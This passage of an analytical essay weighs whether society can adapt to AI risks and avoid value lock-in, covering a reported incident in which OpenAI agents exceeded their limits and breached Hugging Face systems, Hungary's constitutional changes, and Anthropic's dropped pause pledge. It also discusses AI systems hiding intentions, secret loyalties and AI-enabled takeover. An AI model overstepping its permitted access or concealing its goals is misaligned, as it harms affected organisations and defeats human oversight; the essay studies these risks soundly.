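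Governments had fewer means to respond. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that European rules may not cover the model OpenAI blames for the breach, which the company used only internally. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging at least 80 cases in which agents had exceeded their limits, according to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*. OpenAI disputes the allegations and says the whole industry faces similar risks. California is relying on its laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, according to AndreyEx's *Калифорния подала в суд на OpenAI*.

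People also disagreed about the lesson. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, rejects the view that the incident was just a badly designed test. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that within about a week of OpenAI's announcement, dozens of companies had formed an alliance to build open-source defences, and many had signed a letter against banning open-weight models. In November the US homeland security secretary encouraged speculation that superintelligence had caused outages at several large organisations, but investigators found ordinary causes such as a router installation and a software bug, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

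OpenAI clearly learned something, but this was a fairly easy test. The damage was small, another company noticed it, and the agents had left written records of their reasoning. Amodei warned in September that a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months. If he is right, the next serious incident could come before California's case reaches a verdict.

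### Which threats adaptation can reduce

Adaptation seems most useful against threats that cause many small, visible failures before a large one, such as criminal hacking and mistakes by AI agents with limited access. Each incident gives people something to fix. Societies can also prepare for engineered epidemics, because they have already learned a lot about surveillance, masks and vaccines from natural outbreaks. Preparation will help less if a pathogen spreads faster than authorities can respond.

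Adaptation seems least useful against a highly capable AI system that hides its intentions. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that an adversary trying to kill everyone can anticipate people's plans for survival, which weakens resilience. Such a system could also avoid causing the small accidents from which people learn. The best protection would then be to avoid building the system or to make it safe first, and flexibility elsewhere in society cannot replace these capability-modifying interventions.

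Better records of near misses would show how well society learns from them. AI companies could publish the number of serious incidents per million hours of agent work, along with when each began and when someone noticed it. Confidence in adaptability should rise if incidents became rarer and companies found them within hours, even as agents became more capable. It should fall if outsiders kept finding incidents before the companies did, or if the damage grew from one incident to the next.

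Companies could also train some models to misbehave secretly and test whether staff who haven't been told which ones can identify them. If the staff missed most of them, a year without reported incidents would be weak evidence that no other model had misbehaved.

Researchers could test the indirect route by following places where AI eliminates many jobs and measuring whether trust in government falls. They would also need to check whether voters there become less willing to pay for disease surveillance or support international agreements. If trust fell but support for these measures held, job loss would still be a serious problem, but a less likely cause of catastrophe.

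## Whether adaptability prevents lock-in

Lock-in means that the people who want a change can no longer bring it about. After the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, OpenAI could still change its controls, and outsiders could press it to. A ruling party can use flexible rules to make itself hard to remove, so a society that is used to revising its rules may be less protected against lock-in than it seems.

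### How AI could make lock-in possible

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could let an institution pursue a chosen set of goals for millions of years. They define AGI as AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

To lock itself in, an institution would first have to preserve its goals. Later readers of a written constitution have to guess what its drafters would have thought about new situations. An AI system could store the drafters' views in far more detail, and a government could run an unaltered copy whenever a dispute arose. William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, what the US Constitution means.

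Extra copies protect against errors. If each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong about some detail, the majority of three copies will be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. This works only if the errors are independent, so the institution would keep its copies far apart so that no single earthquake could destroy them all.

An institution trying to lock in its goals would also have to enforce them. Loyal AI systems could do this in place of soldiers and officials who might disobey. Fresh copies of these systems could inspect those that had been running for a long time and reset any whose goals had changed.

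Most of what ended past regimes might then stop working:

| Source of change | Past example | Why it might stop |
|---|---|---|
| Death | New leaders changed course in the Soviet Union and China | AI systems do not age, and medicine might stop people ageing |
| Rebellion | Armies have launched coups or let them succeed | Loyal AI systems could replace soldiers |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism spread | A dominant government could control or ban inventions |
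| Foreign powers | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years | One government or alliance might dominate the world |

A regime would not need all this at the start. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which rulers use each period in power to secure a longer one. A ruling group with a 10% chance of losing power each decade has a 35% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. If it uses each decade to halve the next decade's risk, it has about an 81% chance of never losing power.

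Finnveden and colleagues claim only that lock-in would be feasible, and they make the large assumptions that somebody learns to build AI that reliably pursues its intended goals and that the institution already has uncontested military and economic power. They also can't rule out every way in which an AI system's goals might change as it learns. Extra copies of the system would not prevent this if they all learned the same thing and changed in the same way.

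It is also uncertain how much the deaths of rulers help prevent lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues cite Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that without ageing, the average dictator would rule only four years longer. Rivals remove most dictators before they die of old age, so automated armies may contribute more to lock-in than longer lives would.

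In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson objects that even a power that dominated Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. That would be too late to help the people it governed before then. Even a regime that lasted 300 years would do serious harm, and it could last that long with much less reliable technology.

### The case for keeping options open

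MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* compares a society's values to molten glass, which people can shape only until it sets. Stein's *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill* summarises the argument that later generations will probably understand more than we do, so we should avoid fixing our values for them. A society that revises its rules and lets critics speak can find its early mistakes while it can still correct them.

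MacAskill wants to delay choices that may be impossible to undo, such as who may claim resources in space. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, he proposes sunset clauses for major new laws and institutions. Thomas Jefferson likewise thought every constitution should expire after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite network, began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Its members started negotiating permanent agreements after five years, and these took effect four years later.

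An expiry date on a law protects people only if they still have the power to refuse renewal. Suppose a legislature lets AI systems own property for a ten-year trial. If those systems own most of the economy by the end, legislators may not dare to vote against renewal.

Someone also has to enforce a delay. Hanson points out that MacAskill wants a central power strong enough to stop change for a while, and such a power could lock in its own values. MacAskill recognises a similar danger in plans that rely on one leading country or project to slow AI development, and he would divide control among several companies or allied democracies. This makes a takeover harder but gives more participants a chance to break the agreement.

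A society that stays open to every change risks falling into a state it can't leave. If the chance of this were one in 1,000 each year, it would be 63% over 1,000 years. To stay flexible for that long, the society would have to rule some changes out. Finnveden and colleagues similarly say that some stability may be necessary to prevent bad values from taking hold permanently.

### Hungary after 2010

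Before 2010, two-thirds of Hungary's single-chamber parliament could change the constitution. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its ally won 53% of the vote that year, which gave them 68% of the seats. Orbán used this majority to pass a new constitution, rewrite the electoral system and reshape the judiciary (Fortune, 2026). Under the new system, the alliance kept two-thirds of the seats in 2014 with 45% of the vote.

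One early change in Hungary lowered the retirement age for judges to 62, which forced out senior judges. The EU's highest court ruled the change unlawful in 2012. According to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026), the government lifted the age limit for the Constitutional Court in 2013 so that five judges it preferred could stay.

Fidesz also made its changes hard to reverse. The new constitution required a two-thirds majority to change many laws, so a later government with a simple majority, such as 110 of the 199 seats, could not have changed them. The government kept its emergency powers too. In May 2022, about a week before its COVID-19 powers expired, parliament amended the constitution so that a war in a neighbouring country would also justify such powers. The government declared a new emergency the same day.

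In August 2025 MacAskill listed Hungary among the countries whose leaders had entrenched their power. Eight months later Orbán lost an election to Péter Magyar's new party, Tisza. According to RBC-Ukraine, Tisza won 141 seats, eight more than it needed to amend the constitution. Priebus (2026) notes that it did so despite biased media and an electoral system designed to favour incumbents.

Tisza began dismantling the old system within weeks of taking office. In June parliament barred anyone who had served eight years as prime minister from returning to the job. The limit counts terms since 1990, so it excludes Orbán (OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier*, 2026). The state also took over founders' rights in 34 foundations that controlled large public assets, including 21 universities (Republika's *Унгарскиот парламент го ограничи максималниот мандат на премиерот на осум години*).

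In July Hungary's parliament voted 139 to six for a constitutional amendment to end the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom the Fidesz majority had elected in 2024. The amendment also set an age limit of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, which affected the court's president, another Orbán loyalist. It reduced the number of laws that need a two-thirds majority, according to Digi24's *Parlamentul ungar a votat modificarea Constituției, pentru demiterea președintelui țării*.

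Fidesz called the changes "tyranny", according to El Español's *Péter Magyar enmienda la Constitución de Hungría* (2026). The complaint is weak coming from the party that wrote the rules, but Human Rights Watch had warned of similar problems. The government gave the public only five days to comment and did not use the existing impeachment procedure, which the Constitutional Court would have conducted. In April, Verfassungsblog's *Two-Thirds Majority Is Essential but Not Enough* (2026) had warned that a two-thirds majority could repeat the old regime's exclusionary lawmaking.

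András Baka, a former Supreme Court president whose term Orbán's government cut short, thinks Magyar's approach is justified if it leads to a new constitutional order. The government says it will consult the public on a new constitution. That process will reveal more about the government's intentions than the removals do, because the new rules will also bind Tisza's opponents when they next win.

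Hungary offers evidence both for and against the claim that adaptability prevents lock-in. Flexible rules let one party, led by Viktor Orbán, capture the state, and an election let voters reverse much of this 16 years later. But Orbán still depended on people to count the votes and carry out his orders, and he conceded on election night. His defeat is therefore only weak evidence that voters could remove a government that no longer needed those people's cooperation.

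### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out safeguards the company would need before its models reached certain dangerous capabilities. According to the wording quoted by PC Gamer, the policy "implicitly" required Anthropic to pause training if its models outpaced its safety procedures. A company makes such a pledge because it expects to be tempted to break it later, when pausing would mean losing customers.

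On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the pledge. The company explains that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act (Anthropic, 2026). Governments had also moved slowly, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards, such as protecting a model from the most capable state hackers.

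Anthropic also argued that if it paused while less careful competitors continued, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy also gave the company a reason to avoid declaring that a model had passed a threshold. According to Semafor, a board member described the new approach as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

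Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also publishes nonbinding safety goals. Many of the stricter measures became recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic will adopt them only if its competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

Critics complained that Anthropic had let its pledge seem firmer than it was. Since 2024, a footnote had allowed the company to weaken its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that others will copy the weaker commitment but not the new reports. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

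Williams and Freund still came to view the change fairly favourably, because they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise the company wouldn't keep. Their defence of the new policy is reasonable, but it shows how little the old one could guarantee. Anthropic wrote the pledge and was the only party bound by it, so it could drop the pledge when keeping it became burdensome. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists six versions issued in under three years.

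The company can still choose to slow down, as it did when it later postponed a pretraining run. But a pause that depends on the company's own judgement gives outsiders less protection. A regulator or an agreement between companies could hold it to a pledge, while still allowing the pledge to be revised if the evidence changed.

### Which rules should be hard to change

These cases suggest asking whether a mistaken change would remove people's means of reversing it. If a legislature sets wage insurance for payroll clerks too low, the clerks can complain, campaign and vote for someone who will raise it. Policy of this kind should be easy to revise. If the legislature postpones elections or lets ministers dismiss judges, opponents may never get the chance to reverse the decision. Protections for elections, courts and dissent should therefore be harder to change.

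Constitutions can require an intervening election, as well as a large majority, before they are changed. Sweden requires two votes in parliament with a general election between them. Under such a rule, Fidesz would have had to win the 2014 election before its constitution took effect. If the rule had also covered electoral law, that election would have been held under the old system. Fidesz might have won anyway, but voters would have had a chance to object. The same rule would have made Tisza wait until after the next election to remove Orbán's appointees by constitutional amendment.

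Strong protections for an institution also protect whoever captured it first. Impeachment was supposed to keep Hungary's president accountable without exposing him to a passing majority. But once loyalists of the previous government held both the presidency and the court, the new government had little hope of removing him that way. No general rule distinguishes a justified repair from a second capture, but allowing time for consultation and applying the same limits to the new government make a second capture less likely.

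Ordinary policy can entrench power too. Hungary's foundations, which looked like a way to manage universities, placed public assets beyond the reach of later governments. Hungary also required a two-thirds parliamentary majority to change some laws on taxes and pensions. The Venice Commission, which advises European countries on constitutional law, warned in 2011 that this left voters with less to decide in future elections. Surveillance introduced to catch terrorists could later help a government find its critics.

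Protections can also preserve errors that were not attempts to seize power. Switzerland requires a popular vote to amend its constitution, which gives citizens strong control over their government. But only men could vote in national elections, and they rejected women's suffrage in 1959 before accepting it in 1971. During those 12 years, campaigners could keep arguing, and some voters changed their minds or were replaced by younger ones.

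An AI system that enforced the founders' understanding of "citizen" could have blocked that correction permanently. Finnveden and colleagues suggest making an institution resist all sources of change except a few approved ones, such as voting or moral reflection. This is better than fixing particular values, although the Swiss case shows that people may also need to change who votes. Any AI system that enforces a constitution should therefore accept lawful amendments to every part of it, including the part that gives the system its powers.

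### Early signs of lock-in

Election results are a poor early warning of lock-in. A party that keeps winning may still be removable, as Fidesz was when it lost after four wins in a row, and a government could lose its first election after automating the army and refuse to leave. Changes to the rules are visible sooner. Warning signs would include a government keeping emergency powers after the emergency has passed, or giving its appointees terms that outlast several elections. One such change may have an innocent explanation, but several that all make the same people harder to remove would be more worrying.

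Control of AI in the police and armed forces may matter most. MacAskill cites Tom Davidson and others, who analyzed how a small group could use AI to seize power. They warn of systems loyal to a leader instead of an institution, systems with secret loyalties, and a few people having sole access to the most dangerous capabilities. Legislators can look for signs of some of these risks in contracts and command rules. Two warning signs are one company supplying every military AI system and one office being able to change the systems' instructions without anyone else's approval.

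Because a model's secret loyalty would not appear in a contract, independent inspectors would have to test for it while the army still had enough human soldiers to manage without the models.
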